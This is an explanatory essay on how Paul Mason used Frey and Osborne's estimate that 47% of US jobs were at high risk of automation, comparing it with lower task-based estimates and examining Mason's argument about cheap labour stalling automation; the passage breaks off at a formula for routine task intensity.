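# Paul Mason's use of automation forecasts: Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate and what became of it

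## How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%, and why other methods gave lower figures

Paul Mason is a British journalist who argued in his book *PostCapitalism* (2015) that information technology is undermining an economy built on wages. Postcapitalism is his name for an economy in which people produce a great deal outside the market and depend less on wages for income. To show the scale of the change, he used an estimate by two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, that about 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. If machines could do nearly half of all jobs, wages would start to look like a poor way of sharing out income. Technological unemployment occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. A universal basic income is a regular payment to every citizen, whether or not they work.

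The estimate comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), *The Future of Employment*, a working paper dated September 2013. A journal version, Frey and Osborne (2017), followed in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Frey and Osborne used "computerisation" to mean automating a job with computer-controlled equipment, including machine learning and robots. Earlier economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought that, with enough data, machines could now also learn tasks that no programmer knew how to spell out. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something nobody could reduce to rules, but in 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne therefore asked what machines still could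 not do, rather than what they could.

### Seventy labels and nine ratings

Frey and Osborne used O*NET, an online database that describes occupations for the US Department of Labor. It has a written list of tasks for each occupation and standard ratings that allow comparison between, say, a dentist and a roofer. After matching it to official employment figures, they had 702 occupations covering 138.44 million jobs, about 97% of US employment.

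Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand, working with a group of machine-learning researchers and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read each occupation's task list and gave the occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do every task, provided that the relevant data existed, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, nurses, clergy and waiters got a 0.

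Next, Frey and Osborne extended those judgements to the other 632 occupations using three things machines could not do well, which they called bottlenecks. The first was perception and manipulation, because robots handled irregular objects badly and coped poorly with cluttered places such as homes. The second was creative intelligence, because nobody could state what makes an idea or a painting valuable precisely enough to program it. The third was social intelligence, because machines were poor at reading people's feelings and worse at responding to them. In 2013 even conversation in plain text counted as a hard problem, which it no longer is.

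Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET ratings as proxies for these bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence, while social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of the ratings measure the level of ability a job requires. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb rates near the bottom and open-heart surgery near the top.

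The last ingredient was a classifier, a statistical procedure that uses labelled examples to estimate labels for new cases. Each occupation becomes a point with nine coordinates, one for each rating. For every point the classifier estimates a hidden quantity, *f*, which stands for how automatable the occupation is, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 0.5 when *f* is 0, about 0.88 when *f* is 2, and about 0.12 when *f* is −2. Frey and Osborne modelled *f* as a Gaussian process, so occupations with similar ratings get similar values of *f*, but *f* need not vary linearly with any one rating. If an occupation is quite unlike the labelled ones, its probability moves back towards 0.5.

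Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, over 100 random splits. They scored it by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly picked occupation labelled 1 above a randomly picked occupation labelled 0. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Their classifier reached 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This is good evidence that the labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings, but not that the labels are right, which no one could check in 2013 because no one knew which jobs machines would eventually take over.

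### What the 47% counts

The scores run from 0.0028 for recreational therapists to 0.99 for telemarketers. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, those below 0.3 as low risk, and the rest as medium risk. They then added up the people who worked in each group in 2010 and found 47% of US employment at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The percentages add up to 99 because of rounding.

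An invented economy of 100 workers makes it plain what sort of number this is.

| Occupation (invented) | Workers | Score | Band | Workers × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50 | 0.72 | High | 36.0 |
| Drivers | 30 | 0.68 | Medium | 20.4 |
| Nurses | 20 | 0.01 | Low | 0.2 |

The headline figure here is 50%, because 50 of the 100 workers are in an occupation above the line. It would rise to 80% if the drivers' score went from 0.68 to 0.71, but would stay at 50% if the clerks' score went from 0.72 to 0.99, even though the clerks' work would then look far easier to automate. The last column adds up to 56.6, which is the expected number of workers in fully automatable occupations if one takes the scores at face value. Both figures count people whose work machines could do. How many of them lose their jobs depends on what employers decide, and how many end up unemployed also depends on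 what other work they find.

The same happens with the real scores. Maids and delivery drivers score 0.69, just under the 0.7 cut-off, and carpenters score 0.72, just over it. The theory gives no reason to choose 0.7 over another cut-off. In *Behind the headline number*, the Australian economists Coelli and Borland (2019) recalculated the high-risk share with other cut-offs. It rose to 64% at 0.5 and fell to 31% at 0.9.

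Frey and Osborne were vaguer about timing than most people who have quoted them. They described high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They added that the scores could be read as a rough timeline, from which they derived two waves of automation. The first would affect most workers in transport, logistics, and office and administrative support, as well as production workers and many in services, sales and construction. A plateau would follow, during which engineers slowly improved robots' perception and dexterity and machines gradually took on jobs such as maintenance and repair. The second wave, affecting managers, teachers, scientists and artists, would depend on progress in creative and social intelligence. Coelli and Borland doubt that the plateau means anything, because a model of this type, trained on almost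 evenly split labels (37 ones and 33 zeros), tends to produce mostly high or low scores regardless of how automation will proceed.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they acknowledged many omissions. Firms may adopt labour-saving machines only where labour is scarce or capital cheap, yet the estimate contains no forecast of wages or capital prices. This gap matters for Mason, whose own explanation for slow automation starts from cheap labour. Frey and Osborne expected wages to rise relative to capital prices in the long run, making computerisation profitable, but did not say when. They left out regulation, political resistance and how many years it would take to overcome the bottlenecks. They ignored partial automation, where a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others. Their calculation also excludes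 new jobs, because it uses the mix of occupations that existed in 2010.

### Why task-based estimates came out lower

Frey and Osborne's estimate is occupation-based, so every bookkeeper in the country gets the same score. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn thought this exaggerated the risk, because two people with the same job title can do quite different tasks. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they built a task-based estimate, in which the risk varies from worker to worker.

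They used PIAAC, an international survey that asks adults what they do at work. First they gave each American respondent the Frey–Osborne scores for his or her occupation. The survey's occupational codes were coarse, so one code covered several of the 702 occupations and each person received several candidate scores. Then they fitted a model relating the scores to people's reported tasks, education, pay, sex, industry and firm size. They compared the model's prediction for each person with the candidate scores, gave more weight to the closer candidates, and refitted the model, repeating these steps until the weights settled and each worker had an individual score. Only 9% of Americans scored 0.7 or more. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with national figures ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

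They kept the 0.7 threshold and still relied on the original 70 labels, without consulting any new experts about what machines can do, but the scores were distributed differently.

Frey and Osborne score bookkeeping clerks at 0.98, for example, so an occupation-based estimate counts all of them as high risk. Using a second US survey with finer occupational codes, Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks work without either group work or face-to-face contact. The other 76% spend some of their time dealing with people, so a task-based model gives them lower scores. The 24% figure illustrates how much the work varies within the occupation, and is not the model's own count of high-risk bookkeepers. The contrast is greater for retail sales staff, who score 0.92 although only 4% work without that kind of contact.

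Face-to-face contact may not protect a job. A clerk might cross the office to ask about a missing invoice, but software that matches invoices removes the need to ask. Companies reorganise work to suit a machine once it is worth having. In their reply to the lower estimates, *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey made a similar point about farm labourers in 1900, whose tasks varied slightly with soil and weather. In the developed world, nearly all of them still ended up with the tractor.

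There is also a statistical reason to distrust the 9%. Coelli and Borland, who also criticise the 47%, concluded that differences between workers in the same occupation do not seem to explain the gap between the two estimates. The survey data sort workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs differences between occupations. Suppose half the workers in a group belong to an occupation that scores 0.95 and the other half to one that scores 0.35. The average is 0.65, so if the data do not distinguish the two halves, nobody in the group exceeds the high-risk threshold of 0.7. A method that pulls scores towards the middle will report few people at high risk even if every expert judgement stays the same.

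The OECD's economists tried to fix this. In *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) covered 32 countries with the same survey, using a finer classification of occupations and keeping closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. The finer codes came from the survey's Canadian sample, as Quintini (2019) explained in a conference presentation of the same title. Nedelkoska and Quintini put 14% of jobs at high risk, which the OECD reported as one in seven in its *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018). Williams (2020), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, an interview for the *New Statesman*, gave the figure for the United States alone as about 10%.

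It is also easy to read too much into the OECD study's 14%. A further 32% of jobs in the study had a risk between 50% and 70%, and the median job had a risk of 48%. If the threshold for high risk is lowered from 70% to 50%, the OECD share rises to 46%, compared with the 64% that Coelli and Borland obtained from Frey and Osborne's scores. The two figures cover different countries, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap between 14% and 47% comes from how the scores are distributed around a threshold that is a matter of judgment.

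### Frey's defence, and the trouble with the labels

Osborne and Frey criticised both lower estimates. They objected that the Mannheim model included sex, age, education and income, so that a female taxi driver with a doctorate would count as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a cab for decades. This is a fair criticism of the 9% estimate but does not apply to the 14%, because the OECD study left such variables out, as Osborne and Frey acknowledged. They argued against the OECD that nobody had shown how risk varied within each occupation, although this variation was supposed to explain the whole of the lower figure. They doubted that truck drivers differ enough from one another to lower the estimate from 47% to 14%. Two years later Frey told Williams that the OECD had still not answered him on this point.

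Frey and Osborne also pointed out that their classifier reproduced held-out labels more accurately than the OECD's linear model did. That accuracy helps only if the labels are sound, and the labels are the main target of Coelli and Borland's criticism. Accountants and auditors, for example, were labelled 1, although O*NET describes them as interpreting a firm's records, interviewing its staff, giving advice and designing the systems that automate the reporting. To give that label, the experts had to judge that the equipment available at the time could do every one of those tasks, regardless of what later software can do.

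The wording of the question made it easier to label an occupation 1 (automatable), because the experts had to assume that the data were available, yet collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland found that 12 of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations labelled 1 rate average or above on "getting information". They also could find no account of how the experts' opinions were combined into a single label. They suspect that technologists tend to expect technology to have large effects, which is plausible, but they support this only by analogy with other professions.

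Frey and Osborne treat manual dexterity as one of three bottlenecks to automation, so jobs that need it should be at lower risk. But in their own results, the average manual dexterity rating is 22 for low-risk occupations and 36 for high-risk ones, so dexterity does not act as a bottleneck in the numbers behind the 47%. Coelli and Borland found that this puzzle persisted in simpler models and traced it to the labelling.

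The model's scores sometimes contradict the experts' labels. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, collected examples in *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*. The experts had labelled surveyors and judicial law clerks as automatable, but the model gave them scores of 0.38 and 0.41. Waiters had a label of 0, meaning not automatable, and a score of 0.94. Osborne and Frey say the algorithm was right to correct the experts about waiters, and they cite Eatsa, a restaurant chain that opened without any in 2016. Eatsa shows that a restaurant can manage without waiters, but one chain is thin support for scoring the whole occupation at 0.94. Because the model treats every label as a possibly mistaken measurement, a disagreement in either direction can be explained after the fact.

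None of this establishes a better estimate. The 9% and 14% estimates use the same 70 labels as the 47% estimate, so anyone who rejects the labels can't rely on any of the three.

Frey's other defence is that people have misread the paper. He and Osborne wrote in 2018 that it "wasn't even a prediction". It estimated how exposed existing jobs were to automation, not how quickly they would be automated. They noted that over 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and that the share is now below 2%, yet the country did not end up with 40% unemployment. Their critics Arntz and colleagues also warn against equating jobs at risk with jobs lost, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. Frey expects some of that demand to come from personal services, and gave the growth in yoga and fitness instructors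 as an example in the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019).

The defence is right about unemployment but otherwise too generous. The 2013 paper says that high-scoring occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which a reader could reasonably take for a forecast. Frey himself has not kept to the distinction. In 2020 he told Williams that the work was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", though in the same interview he distinguished jobs at risk from jobs that will be lost, whose number depends on firms' appetite for automation and on politics.

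Frey does not share the enthusiasm for a universal basic income that his estimate helped to increase. One of the architects of Finland's basic income trial had cited the study. Frey objected to the word "universal" because he thought that replacing existing welfare systems with equal payments to everyone would make inequality worse. He preferred a negative income tax, which guarantees people a minimum income and still gives them a reason to earn more.

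## What the forecast does in the argument of PostCapitalism

Frey expects personal services to provide some of the work that replaces automated jobs. Mason considered the same kind of work and concluded that it could not rescue the wage economy. That disagreement matters more to *PostCapitalism* than the exact size of the 47%, because most of Mason's argument is about value and profit, and only one part of it needs a forecast about jobs. The argument runs as follows:

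1. Information goods, such as songs and software, cost almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes their price towards zero.
2. Software and digital design also cut the labour that goes into physical goods.
3. Labour is the source of value, so prices and profits fall as labour drops out of production.
4. In earlier crises capitalism recovered by creating new industries, with higher-value products and more skilled work.
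5. This time automation removes work faster than new industries can replace it, and the work that remains to be created has little value.
6. Workers can then no longer buy what the economy is able to produce, and capitalism stagnates until another system replaces it.

### From free copies to falling profits

*Keynes and our grandchildren* (Mason, 2014) starts from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 observation that anyone can copy an information good without limit, so in a free market its price would fall to the cost of one more copy, which is close to zero. Only a monopoly can prevent this. Mason's example was Apple, which could charge 99p for almost any song on iTunes.

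He then extended the idea to physical goods. An aircraft engineer had told him that the tail fin of the Tornado jet went through 12 stress tests in the 1970s, while its successor, the Typhoon, went through 186 million on a computer. *Paul Mason's fully automated reformism*, by Yorke, quotes a passage from the book in which Mason writes that people can copy the design of a jet engine, or a digital model of the factory that will build it, as easily as a paragraph of text (p. 117). Mason expects the effect to spread from information to machines and products, and from there to the cost of labour (p. 171). Yorke objects that a free blueprint cannot power an aeroplane, and that workers still have to make a phone's casing, chips and battery even if its software is free.

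Mason uses Marx's labour theory of value to argue that cheap goods lead to falling profits. According to this theory, a good is worth the labour time a society normally needs to produce it, including the labour already spent on materials and machines. Profit exists because workers add more value than they receive in wages, so employers have less to profit from when production needs fewer workers.

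An invented chair factory shows the effect. Its workers receive half of the value they add, and all amounts are in hours of labour per chair.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and machine wear | 2 | 2 |
| Labour added by workers | 2 | 0.5 |
| Value of the chair | 4 | 2.5 |
| Wages | 1 | 0.25 |
| Profit | 1 | 0.25 |
| Profit as a share of outlay | 33% | 11% |

The outlay, which is everything the owner pays for, falls from 3 hours to 2.25 after automation. The chair gets cheaper, but profit falls much faster than the outlay does.

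To explain how capitalism has survived falling profits before, Mason uses the theory of Nikolai Kondratieff, a Soviet economist who in the 1920s saw waves of roughly fifty years in economic history. Lucas, in *The Free Machine*, lists the four waves Mason counts, beginning in 1790, 1848, the 1890s and the late 1940s. In each downturn employers tried to cut wages. Where workers resisted, owners had to invest in new technologies and industries instead, which started the next wave. In the 1980s, according to Mason, resistance collapsed, so firms could get by on cheap labour and low-value production.

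In his lecture, Mason called the creation of new needs capitalism's "get-out-of-jail card". His example was the early twentieth century, when cities filled with cinemas, cars and electric lighting. These goods were worth more than the old ones, and making them took more skilled workers.

### Where Mason needs the 47%

Mason uses Frey and Osborne's estimate when he argues that capitalism can no longer escape in this way. Andy Newman's article *No, robots are not going to take all the jobs* (Left Futures, 2017) quotes the passage from one of Mason's statements of the thesis. Mason writes that information technology automates work "faster than new work can be invented", and in the next sentence he cites the 47% figure, naming Frey and Osborne and giving the year.

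Mason claims that work is disappearing faster than new work appears, but the 47% estimate gives neither rate. Applied to the 138 million jobs in Frey and Osborne's data, 47% comes to about 65 million. If machines took those jobs over ten years, 6.5 million people a year would need other work; over twenty years, half as many would. Frey and Osborne did not commit to either period, and they left new jobs out of the calculation. Even if the 47% were accurate, then, it would not prove Mason's claim. The lower estimates of 9% and 14% do not refute it either, because new work could be appearing even more slowly.

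Mason can state the thesis without any number. In *Poscapitalismo. Guía para el futuro presente*, a short outline for a Madrid museum, Mason (2018) says only that information technology promotes automation faster than job creation, and that this breaks capitalism's usual process of adaptation. The reasoning about copying, value and profit is the same as before, but the outline gives no sense of scale. Without the estimate, the claim that no new industry could absorb so many people has no support, but a reader who has just learned that machines could do nearly half of all jobs will readily believe it.

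Social Europe's *The new spirit of postcapitalism*, a later restatement of the thesis, puts the potential for automation at either 47% of jobs or 43% of tasks, depending on the study. These quantities differ because a company could automate 43% of the tasks in every job and still employ everyone, at least for a time. The same sentence describes the potential as the automation of physical work, although Frey and Osborne's high-risk group includes many office workers.

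### From the Keynes lecture to the book

Mason's lecture at the Charleston Festival on 23 May 2014 was about a 1930 essay in which John Maynard Keynes imagined that there might be enough for everybody by 2030. Near the end, Mason said that, according to the Oxford Martin School, 47% of US jobs "will be automated" by 2030, mainly in retail and services. He did not name Frey and Osborne, who had described jobs as potentially automatable over perhaps a decade or two. Mason presented this as a certainty and dated it to 2030, the year in Keynes's essay.

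Mason had already drawn the book's inference in the lecture. He reasoned that if physical goods keep getting cheaper, new demand has to come largely from services. But machines can take over services as well, so the remaining source of new demand is what people want from other people. He followed the French writer André Gorz, who feared that capitalism would have to turn ordinary human contact into a commodity. Sex work already exists, and Mason imagined "affection work" and "antiloneliness work" beside it. Gorz thought such a trade possible but believed that its value would keep shrinking. Mason concluded that unless whole new industries appeared, most people's purchasing power would fall, and governments could only temporarily make up the difference with printed money and asset bubbles. This is an argument about underconsumption, a shortfall in demand because workers earn too little to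 buy what the economy can produce.

This account of what the book says about jobs relies on its reviewers' quotations and summaries. Fuchs's *Henryk Grossmann 2.0*, which gives the most page references, quotes Mason on page 165 as writing that information "eradicates the need for labour on an incalculable scale". On page 173 Mason lists the obstacles to a stable capitalism built on information, which he calls info-capitalism, including the difficulty of retraining workers and people's resistance to having more of their lives turned into commodities. Both obstacles bear on the inference from the lecture that displaced workers could find new jobs only if personal services became paid work on a huge scale, which Mason thinks people would not accept. Andrew Jackson's summary of the book on the P2P Foundation's website gives the same conclusion, that displaced labour undermines demand and info-capitalism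 cannot solve the resulting problem of underconsumption.

The reviewers disagree on the number. Belbin, in *Future shock for the left*, reports that a third of all jobs could be automated within 20 years, without giving a source for the figure. He adds that the remaining jobs would mostly be personal services and creative work. These correspond to two of Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks, social and creative intelligence, so Mason seems to have adopted their view of which jobs are safer as well as their sense of how many are at risk. Belbin, Fuchs and Lucas do not mention the two waves of automation that Frey and Osborne predicted. This is only weak evidence that Mason left them out, because all three reviewers had much else to cover.

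By the summer of 2015 Mason had changed his description of automation. In *The End of Capitalism Has Begun*, an extract from the book published in the *Guardian* on 17 July, Mason (2015) announced that the postcapitalist era was under way. He also wrote that the coming wave of automation is "currently stalled because our social infrastructure cannot bear the consequences" (quoted from ZNetwork's reprint). He gives no percentage and cites no forecast in that sentence. In the book, too, he writes that a third industrial revolution should be happening but has stalled (p. 175).

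If firms are not installing the machines, the machines have not yet displaced the workers or caused the collapse in demand that would follow. The 47% was a prediction about 2030 in the lecture, so its role changes in the book, where it can only measure what machines could do if society allowed it.

### Could new work keep up?

Paul Thompson, a British scholar of work and employment, thinks that Mason and other writers on the left have misjudged both automation and the jobs that follow it. Frey and Osborne wrote of susceptibility and risk, but one of Thompson's complaints in *Capitalism, Technology and Work* (2020) is that, through endless repetition, "might has largely become will happen". Mason's lecture supports him on the change in wording, but Mason was already saying "will" eight months after the working paper appeared, so the change hardly needed endless repetition. The complaint applies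 to Mason and others who quoted the estimate, not to the estimate itself.

Thompson also criticises the forecast itself, arguing that Frey and Osborne confuse jobs, tasks and occupations. A task is one thing a worker does, such as entering an invoice. A job combines many tasks under one contract, and an occupation covers many different jobs. An employer can hand a task to a machine and rearrange the job around the remaining tasks. Frey and Osborne have a partial answer, because they went through the task lists of the occupations they labelled by hand, but the scores for all the other occupations do not show individual tasks. Thompson supports his case with the 9% estimate by Arntz and colleagues. That estimate is less independent of Frey and Osborne's work than he implies, because it starts from the same labels.

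Thompson's argument about costs is stronger. Hotels, warehouses and delivery platforms have thin margins and depend on flexible, intensively used labour, so a robot may be too expensive even where it could do the work. Frey and Osborne had set wages and capital prices aside, so this objection limits what anyone can conclude from their estimate but does not show that it is wrong. It does count against Mason's claim in 2014 that jobs "will be automated". By 2015, however, Mason also believed that firms were failing to adopt machines they could have used. Thompson blames this on companies spending their money on dividends and share buybacks instead of investment, while Mason says the reason is that society could not bear the consequences of automation.

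Mason said that a future economy could not generate enough "post-modern servants". Thompson answers, "Maybe, but it doesn't have to". Health, social care, cleaning and hospitality have been adding jobs for a long time, and many old people and parents of small children still lack the care they need. Thompson's point about the growth of care work does not depend on his figure for the net gain in US jobs between 1989 and 2017, which cannot be right. He puts the gain at 118 million, but Frey and Osborne counted only 138 million jobs in nearly the whole economy in 2010, so the country would have had very few in 1989.

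Mason pictures people selling company and sympathy to one another, and it is hard to see how that could support a prosperous economy. But taxes pay the wages of a nurse in a public hospital, so her patients don't have to be rich enough to hire her. Newman makes the related point in Left Futures that care work pays badly because governments have held wages down, and that they could choose to fund it properly.

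But Mason's worry about demand concerns wages as well as the number of jobs. Thompson describes many of the growing service jobs as poorly paid and insecure. If displaced workers move into such jobs, unemployment can stay low while purchasing power falls. Yorke expects roughly this, with low-wage services absorbing redundant workers and owners keeping the gains. So Thompson has a good answer to the claim that there will be too little work, but a weaker one to the claim that the work will pay too little. Newman's remedy would deal with low pay by redistributing income, without ending capitalism.

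### From less labour to the end of capitalism

Even if automation did leave too little well-paid work, capitalism would not necessarily end. Fuchs, a Marxist media scholar, compares Mason to Henryk Grossmann, who in 1929 published a calculation in which capitalism breaks down after 35 years. Grossmann got this result by letting spending on machines grow while holding the ratio of profit to wages constant. Fuchs objects that employers and workers fight over that ratio, and that the outcome affects the rate of profit.

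If the workers in the chair factory received only a tenth of the value they add after automation, instead of half, profit would rise from 0.25 to 0.45 hours per chair, and the profit rate from 11% to 22%. Even if they received nothing, the rate would be 25%, still below the original 33%. Lower wages can therefore slow the decline that Mason describes but may not reverse it.

Lucas raises a harder problem. If software makes everything cheaper, it also makes the owner's materials and machines cheaper, which could stimulate capitalism again. Suppose the cost of materials and machine wear falls from 2 hours to 0.25, with wages back at half of the value added. The owner now spends 0.5 hours and makes a profit of 0.25, so the profit rate is 50%, higher than before automation. The process that Mason expects to destroy profits can therefore restore them, depending on whether labour or the other inputs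 get cheaper faster. Mason would answer that profit per chair is still only a quarter of what it was, so the owner has to sell four times as many chairs to earn the same total. The argument then returns to whether workers have the money to buy them.

Fuchs's evidence against Mason is weaker than his theory. He notes that people in German IT and information services worked 765 million hours in 2000 and 1.07 billion in 2010, and that Apple made $44.5 billion in profit in 2015. But growth in one industry is little evidence about work in general, and Apple's profit is consistent with Mason's view that information monopolies make large profits while they last. Choonara (2015) gives a more relevant figure in *Brand new, you’re retro*. By 2013 some 1.6 billion people worldwide worked for wages, outnumbering all other workers for the first time. Capitalism was not running short of wage labour when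 Mason wrote, though later machines could change that.

Fuchs also accuses Mason of believing that technology will bring about postcapitalism automatically. This is unfair to the lecture, where Mason called power the main issue, and to the 2018 outline, where he said that information technology only makes a transition possible. Lucas describes the difficulty better. Mason declares that an economy based on information cannot be capitalist, yet he insists that people will have to bring about the change, and the two claims are hard to reconcile.

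Lucas also doubts that profits would ever reach zero, however far they shrank, because some goods will always take some labour. Frey and Osborne's estimate does not answer this objection. If machines took every job in the high-risk group, more than half of today's jobs would remain, and by Mason's own theory of value the people in them would still produce profits for their employers.

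## How Mason quoted the forecast in his journalism, and why he expected automation to stall

Mason reworded the forecast several times after May 2014, when he told his Charleston audience that 47% of US jobs "will be automated" by 2030. In his *Guardian* column of 17 February 2016 he moved the date to 2050 and wrote that "the key word is 'susceptible'". In a talk in Barcelona on 7 October 2016 he spoke of 47% of "all jobs", the version Newman quoted in Left Futures in March 2017. The P2P Foundation republished the talk as *Paul Mason delivered this Keynote at Barcelona Initiative for Technological Sovereignty* (2016).

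| Version | Which jobs | What happens to them | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | US jobs | "potentially automatable" | perhaps a decade or two |
| Charleston lecture, May 2014 | US jobs | "will be automated" | 2030 |
| *Guardian* column, February 2016 | US jobs | "susceptible" | 2050 |
| Barcelona talk, October 2016 | "all jobs" | "susceptible" | no date |

Frey and Osborne used "susceptible" in their subtitle, so Mason's new wording was closer to his source. It also suited his newer view that automation had stalled, since a job can be susceptible to automation even if no employer automates it.

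The year 2050 makes the claim more cautious, but it does not come from the paper. A decade or two from 2013 ends between 2023 and 2033, at least 17 years before Mason's date. Readers could easily assume that Frey and Osborne had calculated so exact a date, but they had not.

Changing the estimate to cover "all jobs" inflates it. The 47% depends on the American mix of occupations, so a country with a different mix would get a different figure. INET Oxford's *saving labour automation and its enemies*, which announces a talk by Frey, limits the figure to "47% of jobs in the US". Unlike in 2014, Mason did at least name his source, so his listeners could look the claim up.

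Mason kept the thesis in later statements. His restatement for Social Europe still includes the 47% estimate. A May 2019 video interview, CCCB's *Paul Mason* (2019), takes its title from his remark that information technology "is going to erode the need for work". The remark gives no figure and leaves open whether jobs will disappear along with the need for them.

### The Bank of England's 15 million

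In December 2016 Mason used another *Guardian* column to answer a headline about robots threatening 15 million British jobs. The figure came from the governor of the Bank of England, Carney (2016), who said in *The Spectre of Monetarism*, a lecture in Liverpool on 5 December, that up to 15 million of Britain's current jobs could be automated over time. He credited the estimate to Andy Haldane, the Bank's chief economist, who had presented it to the Trades Union Congress in November 2015. The Bank for International Settlements published Haldane's speech.

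Haldane's staff had applied Frey and Osborne's method to British employment, but they multiplied workers by probabilities to get the expected number of automatable jobs, whereas Frey and Osborne counted everyone in high-risk occupations. The Bank's total of 15 million was nearly half of the roughly 31 million people then in work in Britain. Yet only about a third of British jobs fell into the Bank's high-risk group, even though its threshold of 66% was slightly lower than Frey and Osborne's. For the United States, the Bank's multiplication gives 80 million jobs, while Frey and Osborne's high-risk group contains about 65 million. Comparing Britain's 15 million with America's 47% therefore mixes two different measures and obscures the fact that Britain looked less exposed.

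Haldane cautioned that such projections might be "far too pessimistic", and said that labour-saving technology since 1750 had not reduced employment over the medium term. He also reported that the probability of automation rises steeply as pay falls, and compared the effect of technology to a regressive income tax on the unskilled.

Mason's argument is a reason to doubt that last forecast. The less a worker earns, the less an employer saves by replacing them with a machine, so employers may not automate the low-paid jobs with the highest scores.

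### Five men with rags

Mason's example was the car wash. He said in Barcelona that, within a lifetime, the typical British car wash had gone from a machine to "five men with rags". In his December column, he wrote that there were 20,000 hand car washes, while the number of machines had fallen from 9,000 to 4,200.

Mason argued that automation stalls because labour is cheap. In his account, unions have lost the power to push up wages. In a radio interview, RNZ's *Paul Mason* (2017), he added that the global workforce had doubled in 30 years, which lowered the market price of a worker. Unless a machine costs less than that, he reasoned, owners hire people instead, so low-skilled jobs multiply and productivity stays low.

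In an invented example, a car-wash machine costs £60,000 a year to own and run, and five workers doing 2,000 hours each can wash the same number of cars. At £7 an hour the workers cost £70,000, so the machine saves the owner £10,000. At £5 an hour they cost £50,000, so the owner saves £10,000 by scrapping the machine. The technology is the same in both cases, so Frey and Osborne's score for the job would stay the same.

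Low pay also sustains the demand for cheap services. In another interview, Mason and Pawłowski's *Capitalism is finished* (2017), Mason describes a man who works at Subway and buys his clothes at Zara, and a woman who works at Zara and buys her lunch at Subway. Each can afford what the other sells only because it is cheap.

In the February 2016 column, Mason had blamed fear rather than cheap labour. In the passage reproduced in New Escapologist's *Automation Revolution*, he warned that "we stall the third industrial revolution" because we fear mass unemployment and aimlessness. This does not easily explain what firms do, since a car-wash owner choosing between a machine and five men has no reason to consider the national unemployment rate.

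An economics paper, *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), makes this precise with a model in which competing firms share total spending equally. When one firm replaces workers, those workers spend less, and the loss is split among all the firms. Suppose there are ten firms and replacing a worker removes £1,000 of spending. The firm that replaces the worker loses only £100, so it will go ahead if the machine saves it £300, even though the ten firms together lose £1,000.

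If wages fall until the machine saves only £50, the firm keeps the worker, because £50 does not cover its own £100 loss. So cheap labour can stop automation even in a model built to explain why firms automate too much. The paper also draws on earlier work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who showed that automation can slow itself down, because displaced workers compete for other jobs, which lowers wages and makes the next machine less worthwhile. Mason blames weak unions for cheap labour, but on this account there would be some cheap labour even if unions were strong. Fear could still matter if governments acted on it by restricting machines or subsidising jobs, but the car wash is not an example of that.

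### How good is the example?

Nobody seems to know how many hand car washes Britain has. In November 2018, RMIF's *Institutional apathy makes UK the European centre for rogue hand car washes* put the number breaking the rules at 20,000. According to RMIF, the chairman of the Car Wash Association had told MPs earlier that year that there were 12,000 to 15,000 in all. In written evidence published on the UK Parliament website, witnesses said they knew of no robust count and could not verify a range of 10,000 to 20,000.

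An official survey for April 2017 recorded 12,000 employee jobs for vehicle valeters and cleaners. If 20,000 sites had five workers each, the trade would employ 100,000 people. Either most of them were self-employed or off the books, or there were far fewer sites or workers than Mason suggests. His figure of 20,000 is therefore at the top of a range of guesses. The fall in the number of machines matters more to his case, since new hand washes alone might only mean that more drivers were paying to have their cars cleaned.

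Forecourt Trader, a magazine for petrol retailers, said hand car washes were so cheap because they evaded taxes and business rates and ignored the minimum wage and pollution rules. It cited the government's labour-abuse agency, which received 297 cases from the Modern Slavery Helpline in a year and linked 80 of them to car washes. The magazine has a motive to emphasise these crimes because petrol stations compete with hand car washes, but the helpline figures come from the agency.

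Mason presents the car wash as the natural product of a low-wage economy, but some of these businesses paid less than the law allowed. RMIF added that most other EU countries did not have these problems, although they had the same machines and were also market economies. If that is right, Britain could bring back many of the machines by enforcing existing law, without leaving capitalism.

### Do higher wages bring in machines?

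If cheap labour holds automation back, dearer labour should speed it up. Minimum wages offer a test, because governments raise them at different times in different places. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used US survey data from 1980 to 2015 on workers with no more than a high-school education. They ranked occupations by routine task intensity:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

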